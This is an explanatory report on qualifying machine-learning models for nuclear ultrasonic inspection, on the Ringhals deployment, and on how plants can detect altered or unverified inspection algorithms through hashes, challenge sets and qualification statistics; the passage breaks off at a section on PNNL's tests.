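# Validating AI algorithms for nuclear inspection and detecting altered or unverified ones

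## What does an AI algorithm do in a nuclear inspection?

Nuclear power plants periodically check their pressure vessels, pipes and welds for cracks throughout their operating lives. These in-service inspections rely on nondestructive examination (NDE), a family of methods for finding flaws in a component without damaging it. The European term is nondestructive testing (NDT). Since 2025, one Swedish plant has used a machine-learning model, a program that learns to recognise flaws from examples, as a formally approved part of such an inspection. The approval covers one fixed version of the model.

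*The Nuclear Materials Check-Up* (2026), a feature from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, likens nondestructive evaluation (NDE) to the ultrasound or X-ray at a medical check-up. American nuclear plants inspect their components under Section XI of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code. Ultrasonic testing is one of the more common methods for inspecting components in the code's highest safety class, according to *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*.

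Regulators have had reason to distrust these inspections. EPRI Journal's *Building the Future of Nuclear Inspections on a Powerful Legacy* (2026) recounts that inspectors in the 1980s had trouble detecting stress corrosion cracks in the piping of boiling water reactors, and that regulators came close to forcing shutdowns. (EPRI is the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit research organisation that works with utilities.) In 1989 ASME published rules requiring inspectors, procedures and equipment to be proven on samples with known flaws. This is generally called qualification, the formal process of showing that an inspection system can find and size the flaws it is required to detect. In the 2000s cracking appeared in a nickel alloy widely used in both main reactor types, including at an opening in a reactor's lid. The use of AI is most advanced in inspections of the lid.

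### How an ultrasonic examination produces data

An ultrasonic probe sends short pulses of high-frequency sound into the metal, and the instrument records the strength of the returning sound over time. Sound returns from anything that interrupts its path, such as the far wall, the edge of a weld or a crack, and the delay shows how far away it is. Placing records from neighbouring probe positions side by side makes an image of a slice through the metal. In an encoded examination, the equipment also stores the probe's position so that an analyst can review the data later. Manual ultrasonic testing leaves no encoded record, so AI is harder to apply to it.

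The lid, or upper head, of a pressurised water reactor has 60 to 80 small openings (penetrations). Long metal tubes pass through them into the vessel and let operators control the nuclear reaction. Inspectors move a probe over the inside surface of each tube, commonly using time-of-flight diffraction, in which a transmitter sends sound to a receiver a short distance away. The sound that arrives first, called the lateral wave, takes the shortest route, just under the surface. Sound that strikes the tip of a crack scatters and arrives later. As the probe passes over the crack, the path to the tip shortens and then lengthens, so the echo draws an arc in the image. A crack that starts at the inner surface also breaks up the lateral wave. Inspectors therefore look for arcs and for breaks in the lateral wave.

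### What the analyst does with it

The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) writes guidance for plant operators, inspection companies and the bodies that qualify them. Its *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) divides the analysis into three tasks. Detection means finding real flaws while avoiding false calls, which are reports of flaws that don't exist. Characterisation establishes the kind of flaw, such as its orientation and whether it reaches the surface. Sizing measures the flaw's dimensions, which engineers need to calculate how serious it is.

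Analysts doing this work mostly look at undamaged metal. For one reactor head, an analyst reviews the equivalent of four miles of data, of which only a quarter of an inch may need a closer look, according to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025). Analysts work in shifts around the clock while the reactor is shut down for maintenance. A study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put the time for one penetration at about 90 minutes. At that rate, a single pass over a head with 78 penetrations takes about 117 hours, and the industry requires an independent second review.

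*Applying AI in the Nuclear Industry* (Czeszumska, 2025) draws on human-factors research for the NRC and lists fatigue, distraction and the lack of an independent review as contributing causes of missed flaws. At one US plant, inspectors overlooked or misjudged cracks in the head penetrations over several successive examinations.

Staffing is the other motive. Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) warn of a potential shortage of certified analysts in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, and EPRI expects experienced analysts to retire as demand for inspections grows. Elen and colleagues note that automated analysis already supports inspectors in eddy current examinations of steam generators, which use electromagnetic fields rather than the sound used in ultrasonic examinations.

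### The parts of a trained model

ENIQ's guidance focuses on supervised learning, the approach that fits most easily into existing qualification practice. Developers collect recordings in which they already know the position, type and orientation of every flaw, and label the recordings with that information. Training then adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

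The architecture is the fixed plan of the calculation. In a neural network, it consists of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's results and passes them through a simple non-linear function. The weights are the multipliers in those sums. During training, an example goes forward through the layers, and a cost function measures how far the result is from the label. The software then works backwards through the network, changing the weights at each layer to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats. Networks for image-like data usually include convolution layers, in which a small grid of weights slides across the image and produces a value at each position. The same grid can therefore respond to the arc from a crack tip anywhere in the image.

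Before any of this, preprocessing puts the data into a standard form and removes content that has no physical meaning. Field data must go through the same steps as the training data did. At the other end, a model of this kind typically produces a score for each region, and a decision threshold turns the score into a flag or no flag. With *x* for the recorded data, *p* for the preprocessing, *f* for the architecture, *w* for the weights and *t* for the threshold, the model flags a region when

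*f*(*p*(*x*); *w*) ≥ *t*

With a lower threshold, the algorithm catches more flaws but also produces more false calls. Its results also depend on the model, the other settings and the software that runs it. The approved version therefore has to include the exact model, settings and supporting software that went through qualification.

The training data determine *w*, even though they do not appear in the formula. Two models with the same architecture but different training data are therefore different models. Good data are hard to get because real flaws are rare. *CNNP/EPRI Collaboration* (Watson, 2026) describes two existing sources of ultrasonic data, scans of physical samples and computer simulation, both of which can be slow and costly. Developers make additional examples with virtual flaws, which are flaw signals that software inserts into recordings.

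### Why the model is frozen

Training stops before qualification begins, and the model is then frozen, meaning that it no longer learns and should give the same output for the same data every time. Thiago Seuaciuc-Osorio, who leads much of EPRI's work on the subject, told EPRI Journal that "qualification would be impossible" if the model kept evolving in the field, since the version in use would no longer match the approved one.

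EPRI's first field trial, at a US plant in early 2022, illustrates how easily a model can change. *AI-Assisted Analysis of Ultrasonic Inspections* (2022), EPRI's technical brief, describes how the team first ran the model on data from the previous outage and found that it kept flagging a harmless condition at the ends of the tubes. They retrained the model on site with three files from that outage, after the new outage had begun but before the head examination started. The share of data flagged fell from about 5 percent to 2 percent, and a check against benchmark data showed no loss of detection. Retraining was sensible in a trial that ran alongside the official inspection and had no influence on it. In a qualified inspection it would have voided the approval, because the qualification process EPRI outlines in the same brief does not allow the model to change after it goes to the qualification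 body.

Updating an AI model, even to improve it, produces a different model, so the product's name alone is not enough to predict how it will perform. Elen and colleagues tested a commercial system from the Finnish company Trueflaw on dissimilar metal welds, which join two different alloys. The version they received in April 2025 found 92.5 percent of the flaws and missed three. The version they received in June found all of them but made more false calls.

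ENIQ outlines an option for developers who want a model to keep learning. The qualified model stays frozen and in use while a second copy learns from new inspection data. Nobody may use the second copy's results in an inspection until that copy is qualified as the next revision.

### ENIQ's four uses

How much rests on the model depends on what the human analyst still does. ENIQ distinguishes four arrangements:

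1. Independent second check. Humans analyse all the data in the usual way, and the model screens the same data separately. It may confirm their result or expose a false call.
2. Support for a full human analysis. The analyst still goes through everything, but with alerts where the model has found flaw-like patterns.
3. Replacement of part of the analysis. The analyst looks only at the areas the model has marked as suspicious. ENIQ also puts here any processing that a model does on its own before the human analysis, where human reasoning or experience could not do the job.
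4. Full autonomy. The model does the detection, characterisation and sizing with no human analysis.

An AI algorithm needs qualification if it is fully autonomous or partially replaces the analyst. In partial replacement, no human has to look at the areas the model doesn't flag, so the analyst may never see a crack the model misses there. ENIQ also requires qualification when the AI only supports an analyst who does a full analysis, because its alerts influence the analyst, even though the analyst reads every record and remains responsible.

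ENIQ concludes that a model needs qualification however a plant uses it. This is most debatable when the model serves as an independent second check, because the ordinary analysis still takes place and the model might seem only to add to it. ENIQ rejects that argument because analysts who know what the model found may let it sway them, and the model is then in effect used in the supporting role. The guidance is still in force, and ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), the fifth issue of the network's main document, adds it to the table of recommended practices.

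EPRI takes a looser view. Its short guide for utilities, *Applying Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Reduce Primary Component NDE Inspection Times* (EPRI, 2025), advises that a plant needs no qualification to use the technique for oversight, as a backup to the official inspection. The 2022 brief also exempts running the model on the last outage's data to plan staffing, to decide which components to inspect first, or to familiarise examiners with a component just before inspection. Planning staffing does not affect how anyone reads the data, so ENIQ's reasoning hardly applies to it. But an examiner who has just studied the places a model flagged last time comes to the new data with expectations, which is the kind of influence ENIQ has in mind.

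Most current work is assisted analysis, in which the model flags data and a human analyst makes the final decision. The term covers both models that support a full human analysis and models that partly replace it, so the analyst may have seen all the data or only a few percent of it.

### The head-penetration model

The most advanced example is the model that EPRI and Trueflaw developed for reactor head penetrations. It searches time-of-flight diffraction data for the two patterns described above, arcs from crack tips and disruptions of the lateral wave. The training data came from retired vessels, inspections of new components before they entered service, and test pieces with known flaws. All the real flaws available ran along the axis of the tube, so the developers used virtual flaws to cover those that run around it.

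The model marks a small region for review without pointing to the exact signal inside it. EPRI chose this simpler design because it needs less detailed labelling than the model for dissimilar metal welds, which draws a box around each indication. The model runs on a small computer called the ML Box. Staff collect the ultrasonic data as usual and copy the file to the box, which behaves like an external drive. The box processes the file automatically, which EPRI expected to take under a minute, and produces a report that opens in a web browser. The data stay on site. *AI in Action* (Czeszumska, 2026) describes the same arrangement as current in March 2026.

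Across field trials the model flagged about 3 percent of the data on average, with its settings tilted towards detection. The rate varies a good deal with the data, as the results in EPRI's 2022 brief show:

| Data | Share flagged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US plant where inspectors had missed or misjudged flaws | 13% | Flags on every flawed region |
| New vessel head before service, 65 penetrations | Under 1% | Data without flaws |
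| 2022 field trial, previous outage, before retraining | About 5% | Flags on the known repaired locations |
| 2022 field trial, current outage, after retraining, 78 penetrations | About 2% | Same results as the conventional analysis |
| Test pieces for a mock qualification | 13–59% | Flags on every flawed region |

EPRI links the 13 percent at the US plant to an inspection set-up that was under-represented in the training data. The rates on test pieces are high because those pieces contain far more flaws than a real reactor head. Most flags in the field trial did not mark cracks. About 56 percent came from weld interfaces or mechanical marks, which a person does need to review, and about 13 percent had no identifiable cause in the tube.

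In the 2022 trial, the 2 percent rate cut the data for review from 4.4 miles to 463 feet. EPRI's 2025 guide says that review time in one field trial fell from four days to about four hours. Czeszumska's 2025 slides give two minutes per penetration and under three hours for a whole head. The exact saving is uncertain, because all these figures come from EPRI, which helped build the model, and one four-hour analysis in the 2022 trial was compared only with the analyst's own estimate of nearly three days. But one would expect a saving of roughly this size if an analyst reads a fiftieth of the data. The qualification trials have to test whether the other 98 percent contains anything the analyst should see.

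### Ringhals and the deployments of 2026

AI was first used in a qualified nuclear inspection at Ringhals, a Swedish plant operated by the utility Vattenfall. *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, a news item from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, dates the inspection to 3 June. The original announcement, PR Newswire's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025), is dated 3 June 2025 but places the inspection in "this week", so the work may have begun a day or so earlier. Wesdyne carried out the inspection, and the Swedish Qualification Centre issued the qualification.

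Vattenfall wanted shorter outages, so it chose to have the model screen all the data before any analyst sees them. In ENIQ's terms, this replaces part of the analysis. Leif Esp, the EPRI manager who worked with Vattenfall, called it "kind of an aggressive first step". In the blind part of the qualification, the model had to flag every known flaw before the human candidates could begin their part of the test. It flagged them all, and all the candidates passed.

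The utility then used the system in two consecutive outages. At first the analysts did not trust it and went through all the data themselves, so in practice it only supported a full manual analysis. Within several days they became confident that it was missing nothing, and in the second outage the utility relied on the model from the start. The approved software had not changed, but more now depended on it because the analysts had changed how they worked.

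EPRI Journal reported that by August 2026 the model was qualified for Ringhals 3 and 4 and was supporting inspection oversight at three US plants, where NRC staff had watched it in use. The US plants are thus using the model in the backup role, which EPRI considers exempt from qualification. A route to formal credit in the United States is under discussion. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists AI-assisted head inspections and the development of an AI qualification protocol on the agenda for a January 2026 meeting with industry.

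Other applications are in development. *AI/ML for Core Shroud and Core Barrel UT Analysis* (Seuaciuc-Osorio, 2025) presented a first model for welds in the large steel cylinders that surround the reactor core, with field trials planned for that year. The model is meant to detect flaws and measure their length. It detected flaws well but needed to get better at telling small ones from echoes caused by the component's shape. EPRI is also working on manual ultrasonic testing and video inspection. Fully automated analysis is further off and, according to EPRI Journal, will likely need changes in regulation and much more evidence.

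At Ringhals, one organisation built the model, another qualified it, a third carried out the inspection, and the utility relied on the result. ENIQ's guidance is that a frozen model can be treated like any other software package, with a version number and a record of revisions. But a version number doesn't prove which model is running, and the box produces its report in the same way whichever model is inside it. A utility or regulator therefore has to establish separately that the algorithm is good enough to find the flaws that matter, and that the algorithm now running at the plant is the same one that passed.

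## How can an inspection algorithm differ from the approved one?

An adulterated algorithm is one that someone has deliberately altered or substituted while presenting it as the approved version (the model, settings and supporting software that passed qualification). An unverified algorithm is one whose identity or performance no independent party has checked. It may still work well, and its supplier may be honest.

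Loose labelling can leave an algorithm unverified. Elen and colleagues say the second Trueflaw version they tested arrived in June 2025, but Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* gives July. Both identify the versions only by the month of receipt, so a reader cannot tell whether they mean the same model. This does little harm in a research project, but a plant needs more exact labels. Written inspection procedures have a similar problem, and ENIQ (2026) added a section on version control to its guidance on them.

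### Identity, integrity and adequacy

An algorithm has identity if the copy running at the plant matches the approved version. It has integrity if nobody has made an unauthorised change to it since training began. It has adequacy if it finds the flaws it must find in the data the plant collects. An algorithm can have any one of these properties without the other two.

An algorithm can be identical to the approved one and still lack integrity. Suppose someone corrupts the training data before qualification so that the model misses a certain kind of crack, and the trials happen not to include that kind. The plant then installs exactly the files that passed. Comparing the files will show a match, but the model will still miss those cracks. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, is an extreme form of this.

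Elen and colleagues trained a neural network on ultrasonic images of a stainless steel plate with saw cuts. When they tested it on a section of pipe with cracks from thermal fatigue, it flagged none of the 128 images that contained flaws. The network was unaltered but had not been approved. Its accuracy was still 73 percent, because it correctly passed all 352 images without flaws. A network trained on the same plate flagged 262 of 270 flawed images from a different pipe, with no false calls. That pipe contained saw cuts as well as cracks, which may explain the difference.

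An algorithm can be adequate even if it is the wrong version and nobody authorised the change. Suppose a contractor installs a newer model without telling the plant, and it finds more flaws than the qualified one. The inspection has improved, but the plant can't know this because its qualification evidence is for the old model.

### A raised threshold

An inspection algorithm can differ from the approved one in any part of the flagging rule, *f*(*p*(*x*); *w*) ≥ *t*, including the weights *w*, the threshold *t* and the preprocessing *p*. The input data *x* and the software libraries and hardware that carry out the calculation can also change.

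The simplest difference is a changed threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false calls but also lowers the probability of detection (POD), the chance of finding a flaw of a given size.

An invented example shows how much a small change can matter. Suppose that scores for undamaged metal average 0, that scores for a flaw average 2 for every millimetre of its depth *a*, and that all scores scatter around their average in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Then

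POD(*a*) = Φ(2*a* − *t*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Raising *t* from 3 to 4 gives these results:

| | Threshold 3 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|
| POD, 1 mm flaw | 16% | 2% |
| POD, 2 mm flaw | 84% | 50% |
| POD, 4 mm flaw | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| False calls per 10,000 undamaged regions | 13.5 | 0.3 |

A test on a 4 mm flaw would not reveal the alteration. The inspection would even seem to have improved, because the false calls almost disappear. ENIQ recommends watching the false-call rate closely, since a rise will probably be the first sign that a model has met unfamiliar data. A raised threshold lowers the rate, so a plant would also have to investigate unexplained falls. For the same reason, *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) explains that, for sensors that monitor a structure, comparing two methods'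 POD means little unless their false-alarm rates are equal.

Conventional inspection software has similar settings. Bakhtiari, Shack and Elmer (2016) tested a widely used commercial program for the NRC in *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data*. They ran it on data from a steam generator mock-up and repeatedly adjusted its screening settings to measure the effect on detection and false calls.

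### What changed, and what could reveal it

Hashes, reference copies and challenge sets can expose a difference. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A reference copy is a trusted copy of the approved version. A challenge set is a collection of inputs that staff can run through the installed algorithm to compare its outputs with the expected ones.

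| What changed | When | Example | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training, delivery or a later update | Someone retrains the model on new data | Hash comparison with the reference copy; for changes before approval, training records and independent tests |
| Threshold | Installation or use | A higher setting hides small flaws | Settings compared with the qualification record; a challenge set with flaws near the smallest required size; an unexplained fall in flags |
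| Preprocessing | Installation or use | A filter removes weak echoes along with noise | Hashes of the code and its settings; processed data compared with the reference copy's |
| Supporting libraries | Delivery or a later update | A new release computes one step differently | A list of library versions and hashes; the challenge set, run again after each update |
| Hardware | Installation or repair | A new processor rounds numbers differently | Equipment records; challenge-set scores compared in full, not only as flag or no flag |
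| Input data | Use | The probe set-up was rare in the training data | Calibration records; a change in the share of data flagged; human review of unflagged data |

A hash covers only the files that someone chose to include. If the threshold is stored in a separate settings file, raising it doesn't change the model's hash. A hash also doesn't verify the data coming from the probe. A valid digital signature shows cryptographically that the holder of a particular key endorsed a file, but a supplier can sign software that is already malicious.

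### Why someone might change it

A raised threshold would look the same in the settings file whatever the reason for it. A vendor might raise it openly to reduce unnecessary flags, and submit the result for approval. A technician might leave a test setting in place by mistake. A contractor might raise it quietly so that analysts spend fewer hours reviewing flags. A saboteur might raise it to keep a cracked component in service. The contractor and the saboteur have adulterated the algorithm, since both changed it deliberately and passed it off as the approved version. The technician's mistake leaves the plant with an unverified algorithm.

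Countries have different rules for updates made in good faith. ENIQ's *Study on Maintenance of Inspection Qualifications pending Changes of Input Data* (2024) surveyed 16 countries about inspection systems in general. Eight prohibit using a qualification certificate once its supporting information has changed, even with evidence that the change makes no difference. The other eight may allow it after review and approval. Minor software changes can sometimes go ahead if experience on similar systems has shown that they have no effect. That exemption suits retrained neural networks poorly, because experience with one version may not apply to the next.

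Software can also contain errors when the supplier delivers it. NRC's *Information Notice No. 96-29* (1996) describes errors in two structural-analysis programs that Boeing Computer Services had supplied to the nuclear industry. Boeing did not know what its customers used the programs for, so it could not judge how much the errors mattered for safety and reported them to the customers. The supplier of an inspection model could also be unable to judge how much an error matters if a plant used the model on a component it was not built for.

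### The Idaho security study

Sample and Eggers (2020) of Idaho National Laboratory, in *Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections*, list 19 ways AI systems can fail or be attacked, including contaminated training data, a model compromised during download, weaknesses in software libraries, and tilted or noisy images during use. Their companion report, *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data* (Eggers and Sample, 2020), adds that corrupt input data may skew the results of a model already in operation.

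The security study found that corrupted models can miss cracks in materials such as concrete. According to Sample and Eggers, an attacker could corrupt a model by manipulating the quantities and groupings of clean data. If so, someone would have to check which training records the developers used and in what proportions, as well as whether each record is genuine.

The finding about cracks rests on general knowledge of machine learning, as the study contains no experiment on inspection data and describes no incident. Sample and Eggers note that academic researchers had demonstrated all the listed failures, but that some of the attacks would not work in a real facility. They rank none of them above ordinary cybersecurity risks. *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense*, a later work from Idaho, is about reactor control. A corrupted inspection model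 is therefore a credible possibility, but there is no basis for estimating how likely it is.

Among other countermeasures, Sample and Eggers recommend testing the software and its libraries extensively and leaving the final decision to humans. Human judgment is a weaker safeguard when the analyst reads only the flagged regions.

### Forged certificates in South Korea

There appears to be no public case of an adulterated algorithm in a nuclear inspection. This is only mildly reassuring, because qualified inspections have used AI only since 2025 and an algorithm that misses cracks produces clean reports, which give nobody a reason to investigate. The nearest precedents involve false or irregular paperwork for physical parts.

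In November 2012 South Korea's government announced that eight suppliers had allegedly forged about 60 quality certificates. These covered 7,682 components delivered from 2003 onwards, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea probes forged quality certificates* (2012). The parts were not critical to safety, but two reactors shut down while the utility, Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, replaced them.

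A more serious case followed in May 2013, involving control cables that carry signals in an accident. The head of the nuclear regulator told reporters that an employee of a South Korean testing institute had forged a test result and attributed it to an institute overseas (The Korea Times, 2013). A tip-off had prompted the investigation the month before (World Nuclear News, *Korean reactors cleared for restart*). That October, cables at two reactors under construction failed tests simulating fire and a loss-of-coolant accident (World Nuclear News, *Recabling delays Shin Kori start ups*).

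The government then reviewed the files more widely. World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal* reports 277 forgeries among 22,000 component test documents for 20 reactors, and 2,010 among 218,000 for eight more. Prosecutors indicted 100 people, including a former chief executive of the utility. About 1 percent of the documents in each group were forged, so an auditor who picked 50 at random would have about a 60 percent chance of picking no forgeries, and might not recognise a forgery if they did pick one.

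### Irregular records at Le Creusot

The French case came to light after an anomaly appeared in the metal of the reactor vessel at Flamanville. The French nuclear safety authority (ASN) pressed the manufacturer, Areva, to review work at its forge in Le Creusot. Areva's first review went back only to 2010, and ASN asked for more. In April 2016 Areva reported irregularities in the manufacturing checks on about 400 parts made since 1965, of which about 50 appeared to be in service in French plants (ASN, 2016). Production files contained inconsistencies, modifications or omissions. ASN's *Irregularities detected in Areva's Creusot Forge plant* (2016) explains that some information on forging, heat treatment and tests never reached the customer or the regulator.

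According to ASN's *Areva NP's Creusot Forge Plant*, 21 of the 23 priority cases that the regulator examined first did not compromise safety. One of the other two was a steam generator at Fessenheim 2. The forge had made its lower shell in 2008 by a process that did not match the technical file. ASN certified the steam generator in 2012 without knowing this. It would not have done so had it known, and it suspended the certificate in July 2016. ASN restored the certificate in March 2018, after chemical analyses and mechanical tests on full-scale replicas showed that the shell was fit for service even though it had not been made as the file described. The reactor was shut for about 21 months while the companies established this.

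In both countries, false or incomplete records got past checks meant to catch them. ASN concluded that neither the chain of checks nor the industry's high quality demands could completely rule out fraud. It called for better data security, sampling and cross-checks by outside organisations, and a channel for whistle-blowers. A certificate for an AI model deserves the same caution, because its reliability depends on the tests behind it and the people who report them.

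Neither case involved inspection software, so the 1 percent of forged documents in South Korea can't be used to estimate how often anyone alters an algorithm. Software is also easier to check in one respect, because a computer can compare every bit of a model file with a reference copy in seconds, while nobody can check a steel shell against its approved design that completely. But investigators could still test the cables and forgings years after their manufacture. If someone replaced an algorithm for a single outage and then restored the original, investigators would have only the logs and raw data that the plant had kept.

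## What does qualifying an inspection algorithm show?

Qualification tests adequacy, which is whether an algorithm finds the flaws it must find. An inspection company or utility assembles the evidence, and an independent panel called a qualification body assesses it. Recommended Practice 13, ENIQ's 2021 guidance, adapts both parts of a conventional European qualification, a written case and a practical trial, for machine learning.

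### The written case

The written case, or technical justification, collects all the evidence that the inspection can do its job. In a conventional ultrasonic inspection, much of this evidence comes from physics. An engineer can work out how strongly a crack of a given size and tilt reflects sound, put the hardest cases into the trial, and argue that the inspection will also find the easier ones. ENIQ's general methodology needs this argument because it is often impractical to run a trial with enough flaws to show by statistics alone that the inspection works.

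The argument is weaker for a neural network. Physics determines the echo but not how the network responds to it, and a network might detect a faint echo but miss a stronger one that differs from its training data. Recommended Practice 13 therefore says that the case should rest more on experiments than on physical reasoning, and that a qualification body may need more evidence than usual.

The developers have to describe the type of algorithm in enough detail for the qualification body to judge how it could fail. They also describe the data, which should cover the flaws and components in the inspection's specification, include representative undamaged metal, and contain no bias that would harm the results. They must disclose any simulated or artificially altered examples, and physical reasoning can help show that these are realistic.

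Qualification also requires estimating how much the results depend on the particular training data. One method is cross-validation, in which developers train several models on different portions of the data and compare their performance. If it varies widely, any one model's performance is partly due to luck.

ENIQ's general methodology calls a procedure unsuitable for qualification if it doesn't fully describe the steps behind each decision, and nobody can write out a neural network's steps in that way. The rule exists because results could otherwise depend too much on the experience of the expert who interprets them. A frozen model avoids that problem even though it doesn't meet the rule as written, and Recommended Practice 13 doesn't require developers to justify every parameter.

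### Keeping the data apart

ENIQ divides the data into three sets. Developers use the training set to adjust the model's weights and the test set to monitor progress during training. The qualification set is for measuring the final model's performance. A model can overfit, meaning that it does well on familiar data but badly on new flaws, and only data not used in its development can reveal this.

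Keeping training and test files separate is not enough if both come from the same piece of metal. In *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*, a 2023 study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, researchers trained one network on three cracks in a steel pipe. When tested on four saw cuts in the same pipe, it flagged 92 percent of the images that contained flaws. On three other specimens it flagged 2 percent, 20 percent and none. The first result alone would have suggested a good model. The researchers suggest it may be best not to split data from one specimen between training and testing.

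In the Oak Ridge team's preliminary work, small errors in the recorded positions of flaws caused images near the flaw edges to be mislabeled, which could cut accuracy by 20 percent or more.

### One blind trial

Conventional European practice has two kinds of trial. In an open trial, the inspection team knows where the flaws are and shows that the procedure and equipment can reveal them. In a blind trial, the team doesn't know, so the trial also tests the team. For a model, ENIQ recommends a single blind trial in place of the two, because the operator plays a smaller part and the trial data should be new to the model. The analysts who will review the model's flags still take their own blind test.

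The qualification body sets the pass mark. It may require the model to find every flaw at or above a target size, and it may cap the model's errors in measuring and locating flaws. The trial can also include smaller flaws that the model need not find to pass, to show how far below the target size it can detect them.

Trials normally include worst-case flaws, which are hard to detect for physical reasons such as an awkward position. Recommended Practice 13 keeps these flaws and suggests that flaw types with few examples in the training data may also be worst cases for a model, even if a human analyst would find them easy to detect. To choose these additional flaws, the qualification body has to know what the training data contained. If the developer's account of the data is wrong, the body may leave out the flaws that the model is most likely to miss.

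The fifth issue of the general methodology, dated April 2026, changes little for machine learning beyond listing Recommended Practice 13 among ENIQ's documents. Most of the other changes reorganise the text, although it adds a section on assembling the qualification body and an example of the whole process. It still recommends open trials over blind ones for procedures and equipment, with a separate test for people, because weaknesses are then easier to locate and the team has to explain its results in full. This differs from the advice in Recommended Practice 13. For a neural network, a blind trial seems better, because the developers can explain only some of the results and could use any trial data they see to train the next version.

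The general methodology also has rules for keeping blind trials secret. Staff conceal the identification marks on test pieces, supervise the trial continuously and stop anyone from taking data away. ENIQ asks for particular care with equipment that has an electronic memory. This includes a computer running an inspection model, where leftover trial data could spoil the trial for later versions of the model.

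Recommended Practice 13 allows qualification without a practical trial in some cases, for example if the system has already worked in similar settings and its input data have not changed. This is reasonable only if the system is the same frozen version that worked in those settings.

### Performance demonstration in the United States

American rules once prescribed how to carry out an ultrasonic examination. Inspectors who followed them still missed flaws in pipes and vessels, and comparative trials in which several teams examined the same specimens confirmed that the method was not reliable enough. *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* (Doctor, Cumblidge and colleagues, 2013) traces the reform to a meeting between the NRC and industry in October 1984. A task group then wrote the first version of the rules that became Appendix VIII, which require a performance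 demonstration on test pieces instead of prescribing a method. The American approach therefore relies mainly on the trial, while ENIQ's relies on the trial and the written case together.

EPRI's 2022 brief outlines how a procedure that uses AI could go through such a demonstration:

1. The applicant writes the model's role into the inspection procedure and gives the frozen model to the qualification body.
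2. The body loads recorded ultrasonic data into the ML Box, which reports the regions it has flagged.
3. The body checks the report against the known flaws. If the model has failed to flag any flawed region within the procedure's scope, the attempt ends there.
4. A human candidate reviews only the flagged regions and makes the final calls, which the body marks against the usual limits for detection and false calls.

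The third step counts only misses, so a model that flagged everything would pass it. It would be useless but safe, because the analyst would still see all the data. The limits on false calls apply to the analyst who reviews the flagged data. EPRI also mentions a variation where the analyst reviews a margin on either side of each flagged region.

In EPRI's mock qualification, the head-penetration model flagged every flawed region. The team used more than five times the data that a normal procedure qualification requires. The flaws included networks of fine surface cracks and flaws at an angle to the tube's axis. EPRI doesn't report the number of flaws, so an outsider can't calculate how strong this evidence is. The protocol was apparently still in development when the NRC met with industry in January 2026. The meeting's agenda also included an evaluation of commercially available systems.

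### The arithmetic of a perfect score

A model that finds every flaw in a trial may still miss some in a plant. Suppose it misses a fraction *q* of all flaws. Its chance of finding all *n* flaws in a trial is then

(1 − *q*)^*n*

The 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *q* that makes this chance 5 percent. Solving for it gives

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Flaws in the trial, all found | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
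|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 28 | 10.1% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If an algorithm finds every flaw in a trial, the trial must include at least 29 flaws to show with 95 percent confidence that the detection rate is at least 90 percent. That minimum rises with each miss, to 46 flaws after one and 76 after three.

The confidence level describes how often the test would give a misleading result. A model that finds exactly 90 percent of flaws has a 4.7 percent chance of finding 29 out of 29. Repeated attempts weaken the evidence, because if a developer submitted ten such models, each with an independent 4.7 percent chance, the chance of at least one passing would be about 38 percent. A model that finds 98 percent of flaws still has a 44 percent chance of failing by missing at least one of the 29. A developer with a good model may have an honest reason to try again,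 but anyone reading the certificate needs to know how many attempts came before it.

All these figures assume that the flaws in the trial are an independent random sample of the flaws in the plant. No nuclear trial meets this assumption, because real cracks are rare and the organisers have to manufacture flaws, choosing their sizes and positions. If the chosen flaws are harder to detect than those the plant is likely to have, the bound is probably conservative. If they are hard for a person to detect but easy for the model, the bound may be too optimistic.

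The number of test images can overstate the number of independent observations. A hundred images of three cracks are closer to three observations than to a hundred. If an algorithm detects all three cracks, its true miss rate could still be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Treating the images as independent would lower that limit to 3 percent. Virtual flaws cause the same problem, since software can make many versions of one physical crack. Running a frozen model again on the same data adds no new evidence.

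The bound also pools flaws of different sizes, so if most of the 29 flaws are deep, the result provides little evidence about how well the algorithm detects shallow ones. Analysts can fit a curve of POD against flaw size, but this requires both hits and misses across the range of sizes. *Guidance for Performing Probability of Detection Analysis for Nuclear Power Component Inspections* (Meyer and Holmes, 2022) compares curves for dissimilar metal welds from the American performance demonstrations with curves from two international research programmes, PINC and PARENT.

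The American data sets were generally about ten times larger, yet in most comparisons the curves disagreed substantially. For cracks running around small pipes, the demonstrations produced a much flatter curve, with higher detection of shallow flaws and lower detection of deep ones. Meyer and Holmes list several possible reasons: the demonstration data contain far more detections than misses, the research programmes used shallower flaws, and the demonstration curves included only examinations that passed. They point out that the demonstrations were designed to decide whether a procedure meets the code, not to describe its performance in full. A pass would likewise not fully describe an AI model's performance.

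### PNNL's test of a commercial system

PNNL's tests of Box, Trueflaw's commercial system, were research for the NRC and gave no formal approval. The tests used the model for dissimilar metal welds, so the results do not apply directly to the head-penetration model in use at Ringhals.

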